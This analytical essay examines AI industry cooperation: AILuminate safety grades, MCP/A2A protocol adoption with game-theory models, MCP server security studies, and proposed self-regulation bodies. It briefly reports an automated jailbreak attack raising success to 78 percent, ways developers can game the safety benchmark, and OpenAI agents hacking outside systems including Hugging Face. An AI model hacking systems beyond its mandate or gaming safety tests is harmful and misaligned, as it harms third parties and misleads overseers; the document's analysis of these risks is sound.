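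Suppose a chatbot answers the 12,000 official prompts and the judges mark 240 answers as violations, so S is 2 percent. If the two best small models score 1.4 and 2.5 percent, the reference is 2.5 percent and S* is 2/2.5 = 0.8, so the chatbot gets a "Good".

| Grade | Rule | Violations out of 12,000 in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | S of 0.1% or less | 12 or fewer |
| Very Good | S* of 0.5 or less | 13 to 150 |
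| Good | S* between 0.5 and 1.5 | 151 to 449 |
| Fair | S* from 1.5 to just under 3 | 450 to 899 |
| Poor | S* of 3 or more | 900 or more |

The judges make mistakes, mostly by flagging harmless answers, because MLCommons tuned them to miss as few bad ones as possible. Ghosh and colleagues are only partly right that this matters less than it seems because the reference has the same bias. Suppose the judges catch every bad answer but also flag 1 percent of the good ones. A system that gives bad answers 0.5 percent of the time then scores about 1.5 percent, and a reference with a true rate of 1.5 percent scores about 2.5 percent. The ratio rises from 0.33 to 0.6, which lowers the system's grade from Very Good to Good. The same error raises a system with a true rate of 4.5 percent from Poor to Fair. False alarms therefore push grades towards the middle. They would also prevent any system from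 being graded Excellent, since even a flawless one would score 1 percent.

### Published grades

The first English results, on MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* page, cover 15 systems. No system got Excellent. Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemma 2 9b and Microsoft's Phi 3.5 MoE got Very Good. Eight systems got Good, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Mistral Large got Fair through its ordinary API and Good with a filter on its output, so the grade depends on the whole set-up and not just the model. The only system to get Poor was OLMo, an older model built by a non-profit, which MLCommons had included to show how hard the test was.

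MLCommons added a French version of its safety benchmark in February 2025, and later a trial Chinese version that graded 15 systems without naming them. A draft jailbreak benchmark, which also leaves the systems unnamed, compares each model's ordinary score with its score under attack. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), nearly every system did worse under attack, some by a full grade or more. By 2026, MLCommons also had groups working on AI agents, models that handle images, and financial services.

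The named grades are out of date, though. The 2026 AI Index still reported results for an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Customers choosing a chatbot in late 2026 need grades for models they can buy.

For the first round, MLCommons itself chose Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI because the public was most interested in them, and it gave companies that sponsored the project the option of being included. Under a policy announced in 2025, MLCommons promises developers notice and a practice test before it grades them. Developers can still keep their models out of the results. The French and Chinese results pages list models from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA whose makers had either prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to leave their results out.

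Publishing that list was a good decision, though it only works if buyers look at it. A buyer who sees that a company refused a grade may reasonably suspect the grade would have been poor, which gives companies with decent models a reason to accept one.

### Who did the work, and who paid

At first sight, 125 members are too many for the membership prediction, since outsiders can use the grades and the practice prompts without joining.

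However, members' fees also let them vote, submit results to the speed benchmarks and display their logo on the website. A chipmaker can use a good speed result as advertising. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups often supply a public good as a by-product of selling their members something private, and MLCommons looks like an example. Its size is therefore weak evidence of how many companies would pay for a safety benchmark alone.

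The dues are also modest. Large companies pay $90,000 a year, which is trivial for a frontier developer. If 125 members all paid that rate, MLCommons would collect about $11 million a year to run all its benchmarks, and many pay much less.

People from many organisations contributed labour, but many of their contributions were probably small. *AILuminate* has about 100 authors, from universities, consultancies, chipmakers and government laboratories. Five list Google or Google DeepMind as their employer, three list Meta, and none lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft or xAI, although the paper thanks an OpenAI employee. By comparison, frontier developers employed more than half of the chain-of-thought paper's authors. Fifteen volunteers checked the prompts for realism, reading 30 to 50 each. MLCommons paid companies to do much of the laborious work, including writing the prompts and labelling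 the answers.

Some small firms had private reasons to help, such as publicity. Four of the authors worked at PRISM Eval, whose business is testing AI models and which led one of the project's exploratory studies. A large developer would not benefit from the publicity in the same way. The prediction still holds in a weaker form, since many organisations joined in but there is no sign that many of them gave up much to do so. MLCommons could settle the question by publishing what each sponsor gave to the safety work.

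It may also be easier to find volunteers to build a new benchmark than to maintain an old one. That would help explain why the grades are out of date, but it is a guess.

### A test close to the product

Harmful chatbot answers are much more closely tied to what AI companies sell than bioweapons are. According to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024), Peter Mattson, MLCommons' founder and president, presented AILuminate as a service to business customers, who had "no standardized way of evaluating product safety". If the rivalry prediction is right, frontier developers should therefore put less into MLCommons than into the FMF's work on biological and cyber threats.

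The author list fits that expectation for OpenAI and Anthropic, but not for Google and Meta. Their employees helped build a test that customers can use to compare those companies' models with a competitor's. The paper lists Mattson as a Google employee. The companies revealed little, however, because a rival can't learn how to train a model to avoid bad answers just by agreeing on what counts as one.

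A company can still lose sales if its model does badly on a shared benchmark, which may explain NVIDIA's behaviour. Three of its employees, including the lead author, are among the benchmark's authors, yet an NVIDIA model is on the opt-out list. MLCommons doesn't give the reason, and the employees who helped build the benchmark may have had no say. But a company that gains from a good benchmark and loses from a bad grade would have reason to help build the benchmark and keep its own model out of it.

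The signalling explanation fits this case poorly. A developer that wanted to look responsible could easily advertise its grade, but the AI Index finds that frontier developers seldom report results on safety and other responsible-AI benchmarks, while nearly all report results on capability benchmarks.

### Training to the test

Keeping the official test set secret stops developers from memorising the answers, but they can still train on the practice set, which comes from the same pool. This is unobjectionable if it teaches the model to refuse harmful requests in general, but if the model only learns the suppliers' usual phrasing, its grade will improve more than its safety.

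A developer could also cheat more crudely by making its chatbot refuse every prompt. The chatbot would be graded Excellent because the score counts only violations. MLCommons forbids developers to tune a system to refuse whole topics from the hazard list, and requires the system they advertise to have the same safeguards as the one it tested. It can permanently ban a system that breaks these rules. To check compliance, it relies on technical measures and periodic declarations from developers, though a declaration is weak evidence if the company is willing to cheat.

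A more basic weakness is that testing a model through an API exposes the hidden prompts, because MLCommons has to send them to the developer's own computers. Until recently, it had to rely on contracts and promises that the developer wouldn't keep the prompts. The alternative was for the developer to hand over its model, which no frontier developer wants to do.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind and MLCommons tried a way round this with the evaluation institute AVERI and OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test that runs inside a *secure enclave*, a computing environment whose contents stay encrypted even from the company that owns the machine. Both sides first approve the code that will run there. Google then adds its encrypted model and the tester adds its encrypted prompts,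 and neither can read what the other supplied. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased AILuminate prompts, and MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

The enclave does part of the job of the go-between described in the previous section, and requires less trust in any one institution. But the model was small and from an older generation, and the enclave ran on Google's own cloud, so a sceptic still has to trust Google's hardware and its proof of what the hardware was doing. Philanthropy also paid much of the cost. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* credits a multi-year commitment from the funder Coefficient Giving. If other developers adopt the method for their best models, they will remove the strongest reason to doubt hidden-prompt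 tests.

### Flattering grades and a low bar

An AILuminate grade of "Good" means only that a system does about as well as a small, freely available model, though it sounds like a verdict on safety. The benchmark also leaves out long conversations and skilled attackers. In PRISM Eval's preliminary study, an automated attacker that adapted its prompts to the model raised the prompts' success rate from 8 to 78 percent in fewer than five steps. MLCommons publishes these limits next to the grades, but a manager who wants a single grade may not read them. MLCommons also built the jailbreak benchmark to fill one of the gaps.

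The choice of reference also makes the grades look better. Gemma 2 9b is small enough to count towards the reference and got Very Good, so it must have produced at most half as many violations as the model that set the standard. If MLCommons had used the better of the two small models, the other would have dropped from Good to Fair or worse. Using the worse score protects developers from being marked down because of one unusually cautious rival, but it also means that a single company can't raise the standard alone.

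Developers can come to treat a shared minimum as the target. In the worked example, a developer with 440 violations gets the same Good as one with 160, and has little reason to improve unless it can get down to 150. The benchmark has two features meant to prevent this. Excellent requires a fixed rate that no published system has reached, and the reference should get harder to match as small models improve. But the reference doesn't seem to have become harder to match yet. It is defined as the second-best small model, so only one small model should be able to beat it, yet the later English results gave Very Good to both Gemma 2 9b and Phi 4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters. MLCommons has probably kept its original reference throughout version 1.0. That makes old and new grades comparable, but it means developers are still competing against the small models of 2024.

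## Why rivals agreed quickly on technical protocols for AI agents

The Frontier Model Forum's members spent about a year working out how to exchange information on threats. AI developers agreed much faster on how to connect their models to other software. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024, and four months later OpenAI was building its rival's protocol into its own products.

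### How the protocols spread

An AI *agent* is a system that acts for its user, for example by searching files or booking a meeting, so it needs connections to other programs. Before MCP, every new data source required its own custom connection, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024). If five AI applications each connect to 100 tools, programmers must write 500 connectors. With a common protocol, each application and each tool needs only one, for a total of 105.

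Under MCP, a tool's owner runs a *server*, a program that describes the tool's functions in a standard format. The AI application passes this description to its model. When the model picks a tool, the application sends a request to the server, which does the work and returns the result. Any developer's model can use the same server.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced support for Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) on 26 March 2025. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic’s MCP LLM connectivity protocol* (2025) reports that OpenAI began with its toolkit for building agents and planned to add the ChatGPT desktop app later. Google had followed by 10 April, according to Tech Newsday's *Google Adopts Anthropic’s Model Context Protocol* (2025).

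That December, Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block co-founded the AAIF. It named 49 initial members, with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in the top tier (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). By October 2026 it had 305 members, including China's Ant Group and the US standards agency NIST (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

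MCP's software kits had 97 million downloads a month when Anthropic donated the protocol, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million a month by July 2026. Downloads overstate the number of users because automated systems fetch the same kit repeatedly, but growth this large still suggests that use increased.

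Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), launched in April 2025, lets agents hand work to each other. An agent publishes a "card" describing what it can do and how to reach it, which other agents use to send it tasks. Google transferred A2A to the Linux Foundation that June. *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation* (Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc, 2025) lists Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow as the other founding companies, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

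IBM merged its competing protocol into A2A in August 2025, and A2A's first stable version came out in March 2026, according to Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). A2A moved to the AAIF in August 2026. The number of supporting organisations grew from more than 50 to over 150 in A2A's first year, according to Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations*.

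### Who controls MCP?

The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) sells influence over its budget and choice of projects. Its *Members* page lists eight top-tier memberships at $350,000 each, all taken, and each includes a seat on the governing board.

A separate group of maintainers makes decisions about the Model Context Protocol (MCP) itself. These positions go to individuals, and no company has a reserved seat. The core maintainers, who vote on changes, include engineers from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. But two lead maintainers can veto any decision, and one of them, David Soria Parra, co-invented MCP at Anthropic. Only the lead maintainers can propose changes to these rules.

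Anthropic gave up ownership of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), but one of the protocol's inventors kept a veto. OpenAI and Google had adopted MCP about eight months before the transfer, so they didn't need a neutral owner to start using it. A neutral owner may still have made them more willing to depend on it.

### Two games

Suppose two firms have each designed a protocol, A and B, and each would rather use its own. Each pair in the table lists firm 1's payoff first, then firm 2's.

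| | Firm 2 uses A | Firm 2 uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 uses A** | 5, 4 | 1, 1 |
| **Firm 1 uses B** | 1, 1 | 4, 5 |

An *equilibrium* is a pair of choices where neither firm gains by changing its own choice alone. If both use A, switching to B would cut firm 2's payoff from 4 to 1, so it stays with A. Both using B is an equilibrium for the same reason. Economists call this kind of situation a *coordination game*, because each firm mainly wants to do what the other does.

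In a third equilibrium, each firm chooses randomly, picking its own protocol with probability 4/7. The firms are then incompatible 51 percent of the time and average about 2.7 each, less than either would get by accepting the other's protocol. The danger is therefore that both firms hold out for their own protocols. A firm can prevent this by moving first, because once firm 1 has committed to A, firm 2 does best by using A too. Anthropic published MCP early and let anyone use it, which left OpenAI in much the same position as firm 2.

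Now suppose the firms are deciding whether to take a safety precaution. The firm that takes it pays 3, and each firm gains 2, whichever one pays.

| | Firm 2 takes it | Firm 2 skips it |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 takes it** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Firm 1 skips it** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each firm gains 1 by skipping the precaution, whatever the other does. In the only equilibrium, both skip it and get 0, although each would get 1 if both took it. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, in which lasting cooperation depends on catching and punishing cheats. A compatibility standard needs no punishment because a firm that abandons it hurts itself.

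### Why a strong firm may resist

Firms don't always want their products to be compatible with those of their rivals. In *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985), the economists Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro studied *network effects*, which make a product more valuable to each user as more people use it. They found that firms with large existing networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even when it would benefit society, while firms with small networks tend to favour it.

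A simplified version of their model shows why. Two firms with no production costs choose how much to sell, and each can charge

10 + 0.5N − Q

where Q is their combined sales and N is the number of users buyers expect on that firm's network. If the products are compatible, N includes everyone. Each firm takes these expectations as given, and they turn out to be correct.

| Firm 1's existing users | Products | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
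|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | incompatible | 16 | 16 |
| 0 | compatible | 25 | 25 |
| 8 | incompatible | 77.4 | 0.6 |
| 8 | compatible | 49 | 49 |

Two new firms both gain from compatibility. But if firm 1 already has eight users, a common standard gives firm 2 the benefit of those users, and firm 1's profit falls by more than a third. In this example, firm 1 starts to resist once it has about three existing users. The firms still earn more in total when their products are compatible (98 compared with 78), so firm 2 could pay firm 1 to agree.

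OpenAI probably had little to protect when it adopted MCP, because agents were new in early 2025 and no company's connectors had yet become indispensable. MCP also makes every model that supports it more useful. The drawback for a leading developer is that customers can change models more easily. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) presents this freedom to choose between providers as one of the attractions of common protocols.

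OpenAI was in a stronger position with the interface that programs use to send requests to its models. Other companies had widely copied it without an agreed written standard, and Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, counted "dozens of slightly incompatible implementations". OpenAI contributed a shared specification, Open Responses, to the AAIF in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four Projects to Reach 10 Hosted Initiatives* (2026). Katz and Shapiro's theory would predict such a delay from a firm whose format others already follow, though OpenAI may have had more urgent things to do. OpenAI's own newer interface influenced the design of Open Responses, so the company didn't have to adopt a rival's.

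### Close to the product, and open to everyone

MCP counts against a strict version of the rivalry prediction, because agents are among the main products these companies sell. But the companies cooperated only on how agents connect to tools. None had to reveal how it trains a model to use tools well, which is where they compete.

The AAIF's size also seems to conflict with the membership prediction, since anyone can use the protocols without joining. But members have good reason to welcome outsiders, because an outsider who builds an MCP server gives every member's model another tool, while one who uses a safety fund's results usually gives the donors nothing in return. Many AAIF members also pay little or nothing, because small companies' dues are $10,000 or less and approved non-profits, universities and government bodies join free.

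The larger members do pay, though, and at the listed rates the 26 founding members in the top two tiers would contribute $6.4 million. If the dues are annual, that is more than twice the Frontier Model Forum's revenue for fiscal 2025. Companies can evidently fund a common body when they expect it to help their sales.

### Safety work that resembles a standard

Some safety work, such as common test formats and severity scales, should spread as easily as a protocol. The Forum released its Jailbreak Rating Framework about four months after Anthropic published its similar draft scale, and OpenAI took about as long to adopt MCP. The UK AI Security Institute also built its alignment tests on Anthropic's Petri.

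Developers have less incentive to adopt a common safety format, however. An application that doesn't support MCP can't use thousands of tools, while a developer with its own severity scale can go on selling its models as before. In the first table, this would be like lowering the payoffs for agreeing from 4 and 5 to just above 1. Agreement would still be an equilibrium, but developers would have little reason to reach it quickly.

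Developers that share a format can still rate their own flaws leniently, so honest scoring can be a prisoner's dilemma even though choosing the scale is a coordination game. They can also stay out of the published results, as NVIDIA did with AILuminate.

### Did security lag behind?

The first version of MCP didn't require servers to check who was connecting to them. The Model Context Protocol (2025) project added rules for this on 26 March 2025, the same day Altman announced OpenAI's support, so the rules were in place before most of the growth in use. They use OAuth, a common system that lets people give an application limited access to an account without sharing their password. But Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) still makes these checks optional. That is partly sensible, since many servers run on the user's own computer and don't need a login.

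A2A followed a similar course. Its first stable version, 11 months after launch, added signed agent cards, which let one agent verify another's identity.

Practice has lagged much further behind than the written rules have. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, searched the internet and confirmed 7,973 running MCP servers. About 41 percent let anyone use their tools without identifying themselves. One exposed over 5,000 customer records from a company's internal system. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data, so the danger is smaller than the 41 percent figure implies.

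Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one. In 96.6 percent of the servers, the flaws concerned *dynamic client registration*, which lets a new application register automatically. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project began phasing out this method in July 2026, but the method will keep working for now so that existing software doesn't break. Compatibility with existing software helps a standard spread, but it also keeps old weaknesses in use.

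Two other studies give very different figures. *Exposed by Design* (2026) found that 91.8 percent of 414 internet-facing servers lacked OAuth, though some may still require a fixed password or key. By the same measure, about 70 percent of the servers in Zhou and colleagues' study lacked OAuth.

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned the published code of 14,353 servers and flagged 9.6 percent for accepting network connections without authentication, or about 7 percent after correcting for false alarms. That figure is lower partly because some of the code is for servers that never go online. The three studies used different methods on different servers, so they can't show whether security is improving.

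Kraishan also found a weakness in the public registry where people look for servers. Among servers with more than one published version, 4.2 percent had moved their connection to a different host while keeping the same name. The protocol doesn't alert applications already using a server when this happens. Most of these moves may be innocent, but an attacker could use the same method to replace a trusted server with a malicious one.

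Free-riding could explain some of this. The operator does the work of securing a server, while part of the harm from a break-in falls on users and on the protocol's reputation. That work can be substantial, since the Model Context Protocol project reports that authorization takes up most of the time people spend on integration. But a company that leaves its own customer records open mostly hurts itself, which looks more like carelessness than free-riding. Most of the people who run these servers work outside the frontier developers, so the studies are only indirect evidence of how those rivals behave towards each other.

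### Making security part of compatibility

The large AI applications could change the incentives by blocking connections to insecure servers. In the second game, suppose that a firm that takes the precaution won't connect to one that skips it, and that losing the connection lowers each firm's payoff by 2. A firm that skips alone now gets 0 instead of 2, so it does better by taking the precaution and getting 1. Both firms taking the precaution is now an equilibrium, but both skipping it still is too, because a firm that takes it alone gets −3. The dilemma has become a coordination game, in which the firms only need to agree to take the precaution together.

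MCP's July 2026 version does this on a small scale. It requires applications to check which service issued the authorization code before they complete a login, which closes a known security hole. A broader rule could require applications to reject any server that handles private data without authentication. A company that enforced this rule alone would lose tools that its rivals' customers could still use. The AAIF, which already has working groups on security and identity, could help by setting a common date for enforcing it.

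### What makes agreement quick

Developers are likely to agree quickly on a protocol when a company that doesn't adopt it immediately loses something it wants. It also helps if no company has a large network to defend, if joining doesn't require anyone to reveal how its models work, and if noncompliance is easy to detect. An incompatible connector fails the first time someone uses it, whereas a security flaw can go unnoticed until someone exploits it.

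By this reasoning, rivals should soon agree on a common form for reporting AI incidents, as long as filling it in honestly doesn't expose them to punishment. They should find it much harder to agree on how much each must spend to prevent those incidents.

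## Industry self-regulation in 2026

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed a new body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Its tasks would include writing rules for reporting AI incidents, setting standards for testing models before release, and deciding who is qualified to audit developers. Governments often do this kind of work, so it is unclear whether the companies want to make AI safer or to reduce government regulation.

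### From an essay to a plan

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a U.S.-led global AI watchdog on 14 July 2026, in his essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* and in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). In the essay, he modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers.

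The new body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above a threshold would count as "frontier-class", whatever its country of origin and whether or not it was open. Developers would initially volunteer these models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, these models would have to pass them before release in the United States. The tests would cover hacking, biological threats and signs of deception. Developers would help design them at first, but the body would later write its own secret tests so that companies couldn't train for them. Industry would pay most of the cost, and the board would include independent experts and open-source representatives. Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown if the dangers became serious enough.

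FINRA is private, but US law requires nearly every brokerage that deals with the public to belong to it. It can fine or expel members, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules. Hassabis wanted federal oversight for the AI body too.

The White House drafted an order for a public-private regulator, according to 李's Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The order stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

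### What the companies have confirmed

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had also confirmed several weeks of talks, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). This second article is weak support because it is labelled as AI-generated.

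Almost everything else, including the account of the stalled order, comes from unnamed people. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the talks began before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called on companies to coordinate testing and auditing. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies now planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that even the name SAFA is tentative.

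The unnamed sources describe four functions:

- supporting tests by outsiders before a model's release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- turning the developers' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices
- setting qualifications for independent auditors

The working group hadn't decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. CAISI, the US government's testing center, already tests them, but 李 reports that some members of the group doubt CAISI has the resources to keep up. SAFA's standards would be voluntary, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構*, and Stan adds that nobody has set out what enforcement powers SAFA would have.

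The group was also discussing who should run SAFA. Candidates included Sriram Krishnan, until recently an AI adviser to President Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser; and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. The group had not yet approached some of these people. The list combines political connections with technical expertise, but Barnes and Christiano would both have conflicts of interest, because METR could want SAFA's approval as an auditor and SAFA would set standards for OpenAI.

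There was no public sign of a launch by early December 2026. SAFA's budget and membership rules remain unknown.

### The White House accord

On 29 September six companies signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Trump published it under another title, "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes its four points:

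1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and tries to stop them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team with real authority checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the safeguards.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

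The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and share good practice.

Banks use a similar arrangement, in which one team takes risks, a second checks the first, and auditors check both. It can prevent failures like the one just reported at OpenAI. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began to hack outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). An internal team with more authority might have forced them to listen, but under the accord, the company decides how much authority the team has.

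Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. A public promise can still have an indirect legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives its customers, and investors can sue a listed company that misleads them about its safety practices. But Trump did not include the commission when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

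Opinions differed on what the signing had achieved. Amodei and Zuckerberg called it a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed it as a step towards self-regulation that left other questions unanswered. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that the risks would fall only with legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers. The signed text mentions future "laws or regulations", but Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress is deadlocked.

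### How self-regulation can forestall a law

If the signalling explanation is right, the companies may be cooperating to persuade politicians to drop a bill, customers and investors to trust their products, or worried employees to stay. Their cooperation might still make AI safer, but only as far as these groups demand it.

In 2000 the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett published a model of firms that regulate themselves to prevent a law. A simplified version shows how it works. Suppose that a law would force the industry to take L units of precaution, each worth v to the public. Getting the law passed costs the public K, because people have to inform themselves, organise and lobby. If the industry has already taken s units voluntarily, the law would add only v(L − s), so the public leaves the industry alone as long as

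v(L − s) ≤ K

The least that the industry can do to prevent the law is therefore

s = L − K/v

With L = 10, v = 1 and K = 4, the industry takes 6 units of precaution instead of the 10 the law would require. The public is no worse off, because getting the law passed would have cost it 4, and the industry saves the cost of 4 units. Self-regulation of this kind can therefore be good for everyone, since nobody has to pay for a political fight.

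If an accident makes people angry enough that K falls to 1, the industry has to take 9 units, but it does nothing if K is 10 or more. Companies thus regulate themselves more strictly when the threat of a law is greater. Maxwell and his colleagues found evidence for this in the United States, where releases of toxic chemicals fell faster in states with more members of conservation groups.

The good result depends on people being able to see what the industry does. If companies promise 6 units, deliver 2, and nobody notices, the public gets 2 when it could have had 6 by fighting for the law.

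By this reasoning, the accord should be modest, because a federal law looked unlikely in September 2026. The incidents that summer had made people angrier, but the president's opposition made a law hard to pass. The companies made one page of promises without penalties, which is roughly what the model predicts.

SAFA's history is harder to explain as an attempt to avoid regulation, because Hassabis asked for tests that would become compulsory, and the three companies turned to a purely private body only after the government's version had stalled. A company might still prefer a federal rule that it had helped to write to a stricter one, or to a different rule in every state.

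### What happened in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Five years later the American chemical industry's trade association made all its members adopt Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. In its early years the programme relied on members to report their own progress, required no outside audit and had no real penalty for ignoring the codes.

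Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the results in their 2000 article *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. They followed about 3,600 plants belonging to some 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. American plants have to report their releases of listed chemicals to the government, and King and Lenox weighted these releases by toxicity. They then compared each plant's total with what was normal for its size and line of business.

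Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join the programme. Once in it, they improved no faster than companies outside it, and some evidence suggested they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work.

Later work on pollution supports the finding, although outsiders may have copied the members' methods, which would hide a real benefit. In 2013 Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that plants in the programme released about 16 percent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside it.

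The same two economists found a much better result for accidents, which Responsible Care appeared to reduce by more than two-thirds. This is probably because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and may kill its workers, while the neighbours breathe most of the pollution. If AI follows the same pattern, voluntary standards should work best against failures that hurt the developer itself. OpenAI already faces a class action because its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and code, so it has good reason to prevent a repeat but much less reason to prevent harm that nobody can trace back to it.

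The accord includes an outside auditor, which Responsible Care originally lacked. But the auditor reports to the board and can't punish anyone, so the accord still has no sanctions.

### Does the timing give the companies away?

If developers cooperate to impress governments, they should announce their plans when governments are paying attention. At first sight they do.

| Date | Cooperation announced | Nearby public event |
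|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Four developers found the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) | White House voluntary commitments, five days earlier |
| October 2023 | AI Safety Fund | Bletchley summit, a week later |
| May 2024 | Amazon and Meta join the FMF | Seoul AI summit, the same week |
| March 2025 | FMF agreement to exchange threat information | None of similar weight |
| August 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic publish tests of each other's models | California legislature passes an AI safety bill, 17 days later |
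| December 2025 | Agentic AI Foundation | Trump's order against state AI laws, two days later |
| February 2026 | OpenAI and Microsoft back the Alignment Project | AI summit in India, at the same time |
| September 2026 | OpenAI confirms talks on a standards body | White House accord, two weeks later |

Leaving out the Agentic AI Foundation, which isn't mainly about safety, five of the seven announcements came within two weeks of a public event. Whether that is more than chance would produce depends on which events one counts. If eight a year are important enough to count, the two weeks on either side of each cover up to 232 days, or 64 percent of the year, and seven announcements on random dates would produce four or five matches. If only three a year count, chance would produce one or two, and five would look suspicious. It is easy to choose the events after seeing the announcements.

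A match in timing can be misleading. The companies launched the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts software protocols, two days before Trump's order, but hardly anyone would suggest that they did so to influence a dispute over state laws.

Even a real connection can have several causes. Governments ask companies to have something to announce at a summit. An accident can prompt politicians to draft rules and engineers to look for solutions in the same month. The White House called the meeting that produced the accord, so the companies didn't choose the date.

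Politics clearly influenced the FMF's launch. The evidence for this is better than timing alone, because companies had promised in the White House commitments of 21 July 2023 to set up or join a forum for shared safety standards. But this doesn't show whether they would have cooperated anyway.

How companies act when political pressure weakens is better evidence of why they cooperate. Trump cancelled President Biden's main AI order in January 2025. Two months later, the members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) agreed to exchange threat information, and that summer OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. This counts against the idea that companies cooperate only under threat of regulation, though California and the European Union were still making rules. The AI Safety Fund has reported no new money since its launch, which supports the idea.

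### Which actions cost enough to be believed?

The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 that an action reveals something about the person who takes it only if others would not find it worthwhile to imitate. Customers learn little from a company's promise to be careful, because a careless company can make the same promise.

Suppose a developer gains 10 from a reputation for safety and would lose 40 from a bad result in a published test. A careful developer expects a bad result one time in ten, an average loss of 4, so it agrees to the test. A careless one expects a bad result half the time, an average loss of 20, so it refuses. Customers can then tell them apart before seeing any results. If developers may keep bad results secret, both risk almost nothing by taking the test, so both agree to it and customers learn nothing from their agreement.

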